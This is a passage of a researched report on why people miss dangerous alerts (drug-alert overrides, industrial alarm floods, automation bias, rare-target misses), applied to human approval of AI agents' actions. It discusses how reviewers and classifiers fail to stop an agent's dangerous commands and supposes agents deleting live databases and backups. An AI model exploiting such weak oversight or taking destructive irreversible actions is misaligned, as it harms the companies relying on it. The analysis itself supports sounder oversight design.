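Judging how well doctors respond to the alerts that matter requires examining the alerts they heeded as well as the ones they overrode, as Park and colleagues did. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse checked patients' records to decide whether each alert had been relevant and whether the doctor had responded well.

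| | Doctor heeded the alert | Doctor overrode it | Could not be determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alerts (28) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Needless alerts (354) | 8 | 340 | 6 |

Doctors overrode 355 of the 382 alerts, or 92.9%. They heeded 13 of the 28 relevant alerts, or 46%, so treating the override rate as a miss rate would wrongly suggest that they caught only 7% of the dangerous orders. They also overrode 96% of the needless alerts, which raised the override rate but let no dangerous orders through.

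The 46% is a rough figure. It is based on only 28 relevant alerts, so sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 64%. The three reviewers also agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant. The alerts appeared beside the order and did not require a response, which may have made them easier to overlook than alerts that block the screen.

The 46% figure is probably too high because of how Park and colleagues chose the alerts. They took 200 alerts that the hospital's log recorded as overridden and 182 that it recorded as heeded, but an earlier study there had found an override rate of 61.9% in the log. Heeded alerts were therefore overrepresented, and all 13 successes must come from that group. Weighting the two groups to match the earlier rate lowers the share of relevant alerts that doctors heeded from 46% to about 37%. The true share could be lower still,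 because Park and colleagues picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

Most studies review only the overridden alerts, which is enough to calculate an upper limit. Write *O* for the override rate and *A* for the share of overrides that were appropriate. Then *O*(1 − *A*) is the share of all alerts that were relevant but overridden. The share that were relevant and heeded can't be more than 1 − *O*, because that is the share doctors heeded altogether. So:

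share of relevant alerts heeded ≤ (1 − *O*) / [(1 − *O*) + *O*(1 − *A*)]

The share of overrides that were appropriate differed widely between two American studies of outpatient clinics. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) found that doctors accepted 40% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts, and that 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides were appropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. The 40 prescribers who had each received more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, and only 29.4% of a sample of their overrides were appropriate.

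| Study | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Upper limit on relevant alerts heeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight and colleagues | 60% | 68.2% | 68% |
| Cho and colleagues, 40 prescribers | 90.5% | 29.4% | 13% |
| Study with the highest override rate in Poly and colleagues | 96.2% | 84.5% | 20% |

In the last row, reviewers approved of most of the overrides, but doctors still heeded at most a fifth of the alerts that mattered. They accepted so few alerts that even a small share of mistaken overrides outnumbers all the acceptances. The true shares are probably below these limits, because doctors also heed some needless alerts, as they did eight times in Park and colleagues' sample. The limits are also approximate, since each study reviewed only a sample of its overrides.

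The Alabama hospital's override rate is high enough to be informative even without a review of individual cases. Prescribers heeded only 1,074 of 101,492 allergy alerts. If just one alert in 20 deserved attention, they heeded at most about a fifth of the alerts that did.

The company can make the same calculation for its own checker. Suppose the engineer overrides 45 of the 50 warnings, and a colleague later finds that three of those 45 actions were harmful. The engineer stopped somewhere between none and 63% (five of eight) of the flagged harmful actions, depending on how many of the five warnings she heeded were about harmful actions. The colleague checks those five too and finds that two were harmful, so the engineer stopped two of five, or 40%. But the checker flagged only five of the week's ten harmful actions. If the other five ran without review, she stopped two of ten, or 20%. The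 hospital figures need the same adjustment, because they leave out every dangerous prescription that the software failed to flag.

### Harm after mistaken overrides

Five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review compared what happened to patients after appropriate and inappropriate overrides. All five found more adverse drug events, meaning injuries from a medicine, after inappropriate overrides. In one study of intensive-care patients, reviewers counted 16.5 definite or possible events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with 2.25 more days in intensive care. A study of dose alerts found a smaller difference, with 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones.

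These differences suggest that the reviewers' judgements were related to real risk, but they don't show how much harm the overrides caused. In the intensive-care study, 52 of the 56 events had other possible causes, such as the patient's illness. The most common event was an abnormal reading on a heart trace. Reviewers had also used patients' earlier heart traces to judge some overrides, so patients whose readings were already close to the limit were more likely both to have an override judged inappropriate and to have an event afterwards.

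In the same figures, more than 80% of the inappropriate overrides were followed by no event. A doctor can make a bad decision without harming the patient, just as an agent can delete the wrong database when a backup happens to exist. Counting only injuries would therefore make the doctors' decisions look better than they were.

Alerts can be useful even when doctors override most of them. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them. Only 8 of the 13 randomised trials found an improvement, compared with 50 of the 56 studies with weaker designs. Most of the studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria, and only a few measured whether patients did better. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a 90% override rate as proof that a warning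 is worthless, since the warning may have stopped some dangerous orders among the other 10%.

### Whether more alerts mean less attention

Researchers often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to alerts as more arrive, most of them unnecessary. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) looked for this effect in three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. The records included 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,203 drug alerts.

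Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% relative drop in the likelihood of acceptance, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats of the same reminder for the same patient.

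The number of patients that clinicians saw made no detectable difference. Ancker and colleagues also did not find that people got used to a reminder over time. Of six newly introduced reminders, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline, and patients seen later in the season may already have had the vaccine elsewhere. This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's experiment, where the refusal rate fell within a single session, because clinicians could tire during a day and start fresh the next morning without any trend appearing over months.

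The study shows an association, and fatigue is only one explanation for it. Ancker and colleagues didn't check whether individual alerts were relevant. If the extra reminders were mostly needless, clinicians were right to accept a smaller share of them and may have missed nothing important. The reminders also generally appeared when a clinician opened the patient's record. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff said they quickly dismiss alerts at that moment because they have opened the record to do something else.

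The drug alerts resemble permission prompts more closely, but they reveal little about fatigue because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so acceptance could hardly fall further. The responses to repeated alerts are more informative. When clinicians had overridden a drug alert once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient that year. When they had accepted it the first time, they overrode 58.4% of the repeats. Repeating an override is efficient if the first decision was careful, but if the clinician had clicked without reading, later alerts almost never corrected the mistake.

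In Cho and colleagues' study of kidney alerts, the prescribers who overrode most often were not clearly worse at deciding which alerts to override. The 25 prescribers with the highest override rates dismissed 95.0% of their alerts, compared with 78.9% for the other prescribers in the sample. Reviewers judged 28.4% of the first group's overrides appropriate and 31.6% of the second group's, a difference that could easily be chance. A manager who singled out the heaviest overriders would have found people whose individual decisions were about as poor as everyone else's. Those prescribers would still have put patients at more risk, because they overrode more often.

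### What happened when hospitals made alerts harder to dismiss

Sorting alerts by severity can draw attention to the important ones. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same software to detect drug interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to their severity and added a hard stop for the most severe, which prevented the doctor from going ahead with the order. The other displayed all alerts the same way. Across 71,350 alerts, doctors complied with 29% at the first hospital and 10% at the second.

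For the most severe alerts, compliance was 100% at the hospital with hard stops and 34% at the other. The 100% isn't evidence that doctors paid attention, since they had no choice. The moderately severe alerts are a better test because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Compliance with those was 29% at the first hospital and 10% at the second. Sorting alerts by severity may have made doctors take these more seriously, but with only two hospitals, some other difference between them could explain the gap.

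Doctors at the second hospital complied with 34% of severe alerts, more than three times their rate for alerts in general, even though all alerts were displayed the same way. They must have been reading at least some of the alerts. In Alabama, by contrast, the severity of the recorded reaction changed the override rate by less than half a percentage point.

A Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital offers a larger and more recent example. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed 123,914 prescriptions that its software flagged in 2024. The software assigned each to one of three levels:

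| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.9% |

The level depended on the type of problem, so the effort required from the doctor can't explain the whole difference. Doctors may also have been more willing to fix the problems in the higher levels. They withdrew 67.8% of the prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency, but only 1.7% of those flagged because the drug didn't suit the diagnosis. Changing the drug takes more thought than changing a dose because the doctor has to reconsider the treatment.

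The hospital also had a second reviewer for some warnings. If a doctor gave a reason for keeping a prescription and a pharmacist was online, the pharmacist had 30 seconds to object before the prescription went through. In 295 of 1,384 cases, the pharmacist didn't answer in time. Doctors could still insist after an objection, and did in 60 of 220 cases.

Changes to the rules can also shift these percentages substantially. In April 2024 the hospital's pharmacists revised the dosage rule for a nasal spray often prescribed to children. The number of prescriptions flagged for that spray rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May, and doctors withdrew most of them. Over the same period, the share of all flagged prescriptions that the system stopped rose from 22% to 40%. Much of that increase came from thousands of new alerts about an easily corrected mistake, but someone who saw only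 the two percentages might have thought that doctors had become more careful.

The best evidence on hard stops comes from a randomised trial in Philadelphia, which tested one on orders that combined warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Brian Strom, who led the trial, called this one of the very few drug interactions shown to matter. According to Penn Medicine, whose hospitals took part, the trial divided nearly 2,000 clinicians into two groups. In one group, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The other group kept the existing procedure, which relied on a pharmacist. After 57.2% of the alerts in the first group, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the second.

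The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the first group had received one of the drugs late when they needed it. None of them was harmed. The board had originally turned the study down because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that giving the other group the old procedure would be unethical.

The trial counted changed orders, not cases of bleeding, so it can't show whether the benefit of stopping over half of the orders outweighed the four delays among the 194 alerts in that group. Some of the stopped orders may have been justified, since some patients, such as certain people with HIV, need both drugs. The ten-minute limit may also have made the old procedure look worse than it was, because a pharmacist who persuaded the doctor later wouldn't have counted. A hard stop on an agent can likewise block necessary actions. If the engineer's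 software blocks every database deletion, it prevents the disastrous ones, but it also blocks the deletion that would have freed enough space to end an outage.

### An alert that doctors mostly heeded

Clinicians respond much better to some alerts, even without a hard stop. Massmann, Petry and colleagues studied one such case at Sanford Health, an American health system, in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025). The alerts were for patients whose genes make them slow to break down ibuprofen and similar painkillers, which can then build up and cause side effects such as stomach bleeding. Between May 2020 and December 2024, clinicians heeded 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 62.6%.

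These alerts had two advantages over a typical interaction alert. They appeared only for patients with a particular genetic test result, which a doctor might easily not know about or remember. They also offered a suitable alternative painkiller and made removing the original drug the default. The default could account for part of the 62.6%, because a clinician who clicked through without reading would have cancelled the drug. With most permission prompts, clicking through without reading allows the action.

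The default was the same for every patient, so it can't explain why responses varied so much from patient to patient. Clinicians heeded 96.1% of the alerts for patients with no earlier prescription for this type of painkiller, 70.8% for patients whose last prescription was more than 409 days old, and 25.1% for patients with a more recent one. Massmann and colleagues chose the 409-day cutoff after looking at the responses, which probably exaggerates the contrast between the last two groups, but not their contrast with the first group.

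Clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug without trouble could go on taking it. That is a good reason to override an allergy alert, but a weaker one for these painkillers, because their serious side effects come mainly from high doses over a long period. An engineer who has approved the same kind of deletion every week for months can make a similar mistake. The earlier deletions did no damage because the files were backed up or nobody needed them, but the files in today's request may be needed and have no backup.

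## How reliable are people who answer industrial alarms?

Safety engineers at chemical plants and refineries have to estimate how often people will fail when they respond to alarms, and they customarily assume one failure in ten. At that rate, people would catch 90% of the dangers that set off an alarm, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. But the one-in-ten figure is more a convention than a measurement, and it depends on conditions that most permission prompts don't meet.

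### What an alarm is for

A few operators in a control room run a plant from screens and panels. *Lead process safety metrics*, guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, describes an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. It is typically a sound with a flashing light and a message, usually triggered when a measurement passes a set limit. For example, if the level in a petrol tank rises too high during a delivery, the alarm sounds and the operator stops the pump.

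HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises plants to raise alarms only for things that deserve the operator's attention. An alarm therefore means that something is probably wrong, whereas most permission prompts concern harmless actions that the user should approve.

British law requires the owner of a hazardous plant to make the risk of a major accident as low as is reasonably practicable. The operator who answers alarms is one safeguard, alongside equipment such as relief valves and automatic shutdowns. Engineers can test how often a valve sticks, but without a comparable number for the operator, they can't tell whether the plant needs another valve.

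Plants could automate every response instead of relying on people, but a simple automatic shutdown can't recognise a false alarm. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) calls human response a potentially great safeguard because people can recognise false alarms and avoid shutting down the plant unnecessarily.

### How engineers calculate the risk

The usual method is layer of protection analysis. Engineers start with one cause of one accident and estimate how often it occurs. They list the safeguards that could each stop the accident unaided, and give each one a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it doesn't work when needed. Then they multiply:

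accident frequency = frequency of the cause × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the failure probabilities of the safeguards.

Suppose the gauge that controls the filling of a petrol tank sticks during a delivery once every ten years. A separate sensor then sets off a high-level alarm, and the operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten. If he fails, an automatic valve should cut off the flow, but it fails one time in 20. (These figures are invented.)

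| | Figure |
|---|---|
| Gauge sticks during a delivery | 0.1 per year |
| Operator fails to stop the delivery after the alarm | 0.1 |
| Automatic valve fails | 0.05 |
| Tank overflows | 0.0005 per year, or once in 2,000 years |

If the company tolerates one overflow every 1,000 years, the tank meets that limit. Without the operator, it would overflow once every 200 years, and the company would have to add another safeguard. Whether the company needs that safeguard therefore depends on the 0.1, which engineers call the operator's credit.

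The multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently. If the alarm took its reading from the gauge that stuck, it would stay silent, and the operator's failure probability would be 1 however competent he was. The tank would then overflow once in 200 years.

### The credit and its conditions

According to HSE, the typical assumption for a well-designed system is that the operator has a 0.1 probability of failing to take the correct action. A company that takes exceptional care over its alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking them, may achieve 0.01, the lowest probability HSE allows.

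HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm and its operator as a "low integrity" safeguard if they are claimed to reduce a risk by a factor of up to ten. If the claimed factor is higher, they count as a safety instrumented system, like an automatic shutdown, and must meet stricter requirements. The factor covers the sensor, the alarm, the operator and whatever the operator uses to stop the accident, so a claim of ten leaves no allowance for a failed sensor if the operator alone fails one time in ten. HSE deliberately doesn't say in this guidance how reliable an operator is, and warns that assessing this needs an expert and is open to error.

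*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* states that any safeguard must be specific, auditable, independent and dependable to earn credit. HSE gives more concrete conditions for claiming a failure probability below 0.1 for an alarm, taken from EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems. The alarm should be independent of the system that controls the plant. It should look different from other alarms and stay in view while it is active. The operator should be trained in a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same. The company should also state and verify the operator's workload and performance.

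The operator also needs enough time to respond. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for testing whether an alarm should get a credit of 0.1. The tool considers how soon the operator must respond, how long he takes to decide and how long he takes to act. If the petrol tank will overflow 20 minutes after the alarm, and the operator needs five minutes to work out what is happening and ten to reach the valve and close it, he has five minutes to spare. If he is 15 minutes from the valve, he can't close it in time, so the alarm should get no credit. Estimates of his response time should allow for interruptions, because, as *LOPA and Human Factors* (2010) points out, an operator almost always has other tasks under way when an alarm sounds.

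### What the numbers are based on

HSE presents 0.1 as an assumption. More detailed figures come from the nuclear industry. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, estimated how often a control-room operator fails to act on an alarm in time. Their draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which preceded a final version in 1983, makes the answer depend heavily on how many alarms compete for attention:

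| Alarms sounding at about the same time | Average chance of failing to act on any one of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.06% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 11–15 | 10% |
| 16–20 | 15% |
| 21–40 | 20% |
| More than 40 | 25% |

The model assumes the operator deals with the alarms one after another. He has a 0.0001 chance of failing to act on the first and a 0.001 chance of failing to act on the second. The chance then roughly doubles with each alarm until it reaches 0.25 at the tenth, and stays there for any later alarms. The probabilities for ten alarms add up to about 0.51, so the average is about 0.05 per alarm.

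These numbers are mostly based on judgement. Swain and Guttmann called them speculative and wrote that no data existed for estimating the chance of missing a single alarm. They took the 25% ceiling from their general estimate of errors under high stress. They also wrote that each figure could be too high or too low by a factor of about ten, so the 5% for ten alarms could be anything from 0.5% to 50%. The table supports the claim that people miss more alarms when several compete for their attention, but a company can't use it to work out whether its operators miss 5% or 20%.

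Based on data about people on guard duty, Swain and Guttmann thought that a history of frequent false alarms might raise the chance of missing a single alarm tenfold or more. In an earlier study of nuclear plants, operators had estimated that between 15% and 50% of their alarms were false. In some control rooms, people wedged coins into the silencing button to keep the horn off, much as many Claude Code users have turned off their permission prompts.

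The handbook's 0.01% for a single alarm and the customary 10% measure different things. Swain and Guttmann counted only whether the operator responded in time, and a decision to do nothing counted as a response. HSE's 10% is the chance that the operator fails to take the correct action, so it also includes misunderstanding the problem and choosing the wrong remedy. In the handbook's table, the chance of not responding reaches 10% with 11 to 15 alarms. A company that assumes the customary 10% during a bigger burst of alarms is therefore assuming more reliability than the handbook supports, even if every response is correct.

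An operator who misses an alarm is unlikely to notice it later. Once he has silenced the sound and stopped the flashing, the alarm's light stays on among 20 or more others. Swain and Guttmann put his chance of spotting it at 5% each time he looks over the panel, or 19% after four hourly looks. They also assumed that when one operator misses an alarm, a second will miss it 15% of the time. If each operator missed one alarm in 10,000, both would miss about one in 67,000, compared with one in 100 million if their errors were independent.

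### Alarm rates and alarm floods

Too many alarms make operators unreliable, so the industry sets limits on how many they should receive. ABB, which makes industrial control systems, reports that under the EEMUA 191 guideline an operator should average fewer than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and receive fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. About 5% of alarms should have high priority and 15% medium priority, so that the urgent ones stand out.

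Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* gives a looser typical target of fewer than 288 alarms a day for each operator, or two every ten minutes, and advises action above 432 a day, or three every ten minutes. IChemE defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can effectively manage them, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. This definition draws on EEMUA's guidance and ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm management.

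The engineer who answers 200 permission prompts in an eight-hour day receives about four every ten minutes, which is more than Emerson's action limit and about four times EEMUA's limit for the average rate. She would need to receive fewer than 48 a day to meet the EEMUA limit. Even 48 may be too many, because Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts. The comparison with alarms is imperfect, since a prompt may take only seconds to answer, while an alarm can lead to an hour's work.

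Plants have often exceeded these limits. The nuclear operators in the earlier study reported two to 30 alarms an hour under normal conditions, depending on the situation. Thirty an hour is five every ten minutes.

HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions on 25 September 1998 killed two people, injured eight, and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. Operators there received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. During one incident, 8,500 alarms arrived at 12 a minute. The ordinary daily rate was two to three times EEMUA's limit but, even if one operator received all the alarms, below the level at which Emerson advises action. A plant can evidently stay within one published limit while its operators ignore alarms. However, a plant investigated after an accident is not typical, and the alarm rate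 alone doesn't show why these operators ignored their alarms.

The best-known alarm flood preceded an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, which injured 26 people. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a control valve was shut when the control system showed it as open. The screens didn't give operators the overview of the process they needed, and too many alarms made their response less effective. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

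The official 1997 investigation report found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is 25 a minute, 25 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins. The handbook's table would give each alarm a 25% chance of going unanswered, which seems far too low, since nobody could have read them all. Swain and Guttmann allowed for such cases by putting the upper limit for that chance at 99.9%. They noted that alarms in a major accident can be so numerous that operators deliberately ignore them.

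Fewer alarms might not have prevented the accident. The operators had to find a closed valve that their instruments showed as open, so the information they needed to make sense of the alarms was wrong.

### Which agent approvals could claim the credit

A layer of protection analysis shows what the credit would be worth to the company with the cloud-management agent. Suppose the agent tries to delete a live database once a year, and the backup turns out to be unusable one time in ten. With nobody reviewing the deletion, the company permanently loses a database once in ten years. The reviewer's failure probability determines how much that improves:

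| Reviewer | Chance of approving the deletion | Permanent loss of a database |
|---|---|---|
| An operator who earns the usual credit | 10% | Once in 100 years |
| Yan's participants, judging each action | 40% | Once in 25 years |
| Anthropic's testers | 86% | Once in 12 years |

The last two rows assume that people would respond to this deletion as they did to the harmful requests in the experiments. The company could easily use 0.1 in its risk assessment, because that is the customary figure for a person. The true figure is closer to 0.86, so the company would think it was about eight times safer than it was.

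An ordinary permission prompt is not the clear signal required, because it looks much the same whether the action is harmless or disastrous. It also lacks a known response. The control-room operator has instructions for each important alarm, but the engineer has to work out for herself whether this deletion is safe. Her workload would also be hard to justify at 200 prompts a day, and few companies could verify her performance as required.

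Blocking pre-approval does meet the condition that people have enough time to respond, because a blocked deletion waits for an answer, whereas a tank keeps filling while its alarm goes unanswered. A backlog of prompts is therefore less dangerous than an alarm flood, but the engineer may clear it by approving everything. Swain and Guttmann's table doesn't apply to prompts for this reason, since it estimates how often people fail to respond, and a careless approver responds promptly with the wrong answer.

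Independence is harder to judge. If the agent writes the explanation in the approval prompt, it will probably pass any misunderstanding of the task on to the reviewer, who is then like an operator whose alarm is wired to the broken gauge. Backups may not be independent either. If the agent's account has permission to delete them, one mistaken clean-up can remove both the database and its backup, so the company can't calculate the chance of losing both by multiplying the chances of losing each.

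Anthropic's experiment shows how much this can matter when a person reviews what an automated checker has let through. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' decisions had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused 13.6% of those 116, or about 16. They refused six, or 5%, probably because the commands that looked harmless to the classifier also looked harmless to people. A company that multiplied the two failure rates would overestimate what its reviewers add.

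Sampled review and sign-off after the fact can't qualify for the credit in the company's case, because the sample leaves out most of the harmful actions and sign-off comes too late to prevent the irreversible ones. A notification could qualify only if the company designed it like a plant alarm, with a separate system that detects a specific danger and someone on duty who has time to stop the action.

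The case for assuming a 0.1 probability of human failure is strongest for approvals that are rare and narrow. Suppose the agent can prepare payments, but separate software holds any payment above £10,000 to a new bank account. A member of the finance team must phone the supplier, using a number from the company's own records, and refuse the payment if the account details don't match. The request has a clear meaning, the response is always the same, the payment is on hold during the check, and the evidence doesn't come from the agent. If such requests arrive a few times a week, 0.1 is a reasonable starting assumption, though the company should test it before relying on it.

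For some dangers, even that may not be enough. In 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England and started a fire. Regulators, industry and trade unions then agreed new standards for large petrol tanks. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) made fully automatic overfill protection the benchmark, so that stopping an overflow would not depend on an operator answering an alarm. The company could similarly protect its live databases by giving the agent an account that can't delete them.

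## Why do people who look still miss the harmful action?

A person can read a request, have the facts that show it is harmful, and still approve it. Experiments suggest this happens partly because people trust the machine and partly because harm is rare. People who trust a machine tend to accept what it proposes and stop looking for what it doesn't mention. In one experiment, they followed 65% of its false instructions. People who rarely see harmful items want stronger evidence before they call anything harmful. In another experiment, they missed 30% of rare targets but only 7% of common ones. An agent that is usually right encourages both tendencies, because its user has good reason to trust it and rarely sees it do damage.

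### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking, leads to errors of commission and omission. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, the company's agent asks to delete a database that it describes as unused. The engineer approves, although a chart on her other screen shows customers using the database. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. If an automated checker flags 50 of the week's 1,000 actions, the engineer may stop looking at the other 950.

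Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research, describes 80 students who each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

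The aid did not flag six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of those six on average, while students without it missed 3%. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed it 65% of the time. Only one student never followed a false instruction, and 23% followed all six.

On average, these students underestimated the aid. They thought about 82% of its instructions were correct, when 94% were. Knowing that a machine makes mistakes evidently doesn't make people check each instruction, at least when they are busy. The joystick took most of the students' attention, much as writing code takes most of the engineer's. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, also links complacency to other tasks competing for attention.

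The aid still did more good than harm. Students who had it handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for students without it, because the aid was right about most events. A company could similarly find that an engineer working with an agent makes fewer mistakes than the engineer alone, even though the engineer catches few of the agent's mistakes.

Professional pilots have made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system gave a false alarm of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire to check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

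### How much of the error the advice causes

People also make mistakes without bad advice, so a fair measure of automation bias compares the same decisions with and without bad advice. The systematic review in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) pooled four healthcare experiments that allowed this comparison. Participants who received wrong computer output made the matching error in 231 of 427 cases (54%), while those who didn't receive it made the same error in 172 of 407 (42%). After weighting the experiments, Goddard estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% interval 11% to 44%). Most of the errors people made after wrong advice would probably have happened without it, because the cases were hard.

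Four other studies in her review recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a computer. The clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. In one study, 7% of answers went from right to wrong, but the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%. These rates are much lower than the students' 65% partly because they count every case, including those where the computer was helpful.

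An experiment with mammograms found a much larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram had a suggested grade beside it, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

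| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but even they gave the wrong grade in more than half of these cases. The table somewhat exaggerates the harm from bad advice, because it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion, and the right suggestions presumably helped them. But the result can't be explained by wrong suggestions being rare, since nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

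Advice from a language model may be harder to resist because it comes with a fluent explanation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

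The physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for the quality of their reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference, averaged over all six cases, was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 20. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the physicians lost about 28 points on those. The loss was probably greater among those who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted it. The training clearly didn't fully protect the physicians, but the trial can't show how much it helped because everyone in the trial had taken it.

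ChatGPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but people may become worse at catching the mistakes that remain. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, which makes clinicians less able to detect the automation's failures. It also describes people who opened the information showing that the advice was wrong and followed the advice anyway. A log of what an engineer opened before she approved a request therefore can't prove that she took it in.

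### Missing what is rare

Rarity makes people more likely to miss a target, even when no machine is advising them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that these people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

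Fleck and Mitroff found a similar pattern when they asked people to search displays of objects for a tool. Ten participants missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 31% when 2% did. Another ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and after these corrections they missed only 10% of the rare tools. Many of the misses therefore came from people who had noticed the tool but had already pressed "no tool" out of habit. Participants answered in less than three seconds on average. An engineer who clicks through prompts at that speed may also recognise a dangerous command just after she approves it, when it is already running.

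*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether experts miss rare targets in their real work. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms there showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed at the hospital, seven were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

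The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real. But in the laboratory they knew they were in a test, which could have made them more careful. An earlier laboratory study found no significant effect of a disease's rarity on how accurately radiologists detected it, although a reanalysis found that rarity changed how confident they were.

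Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which airport security officers and radiologists responded to rarity much as untrained people did. Its pooled analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

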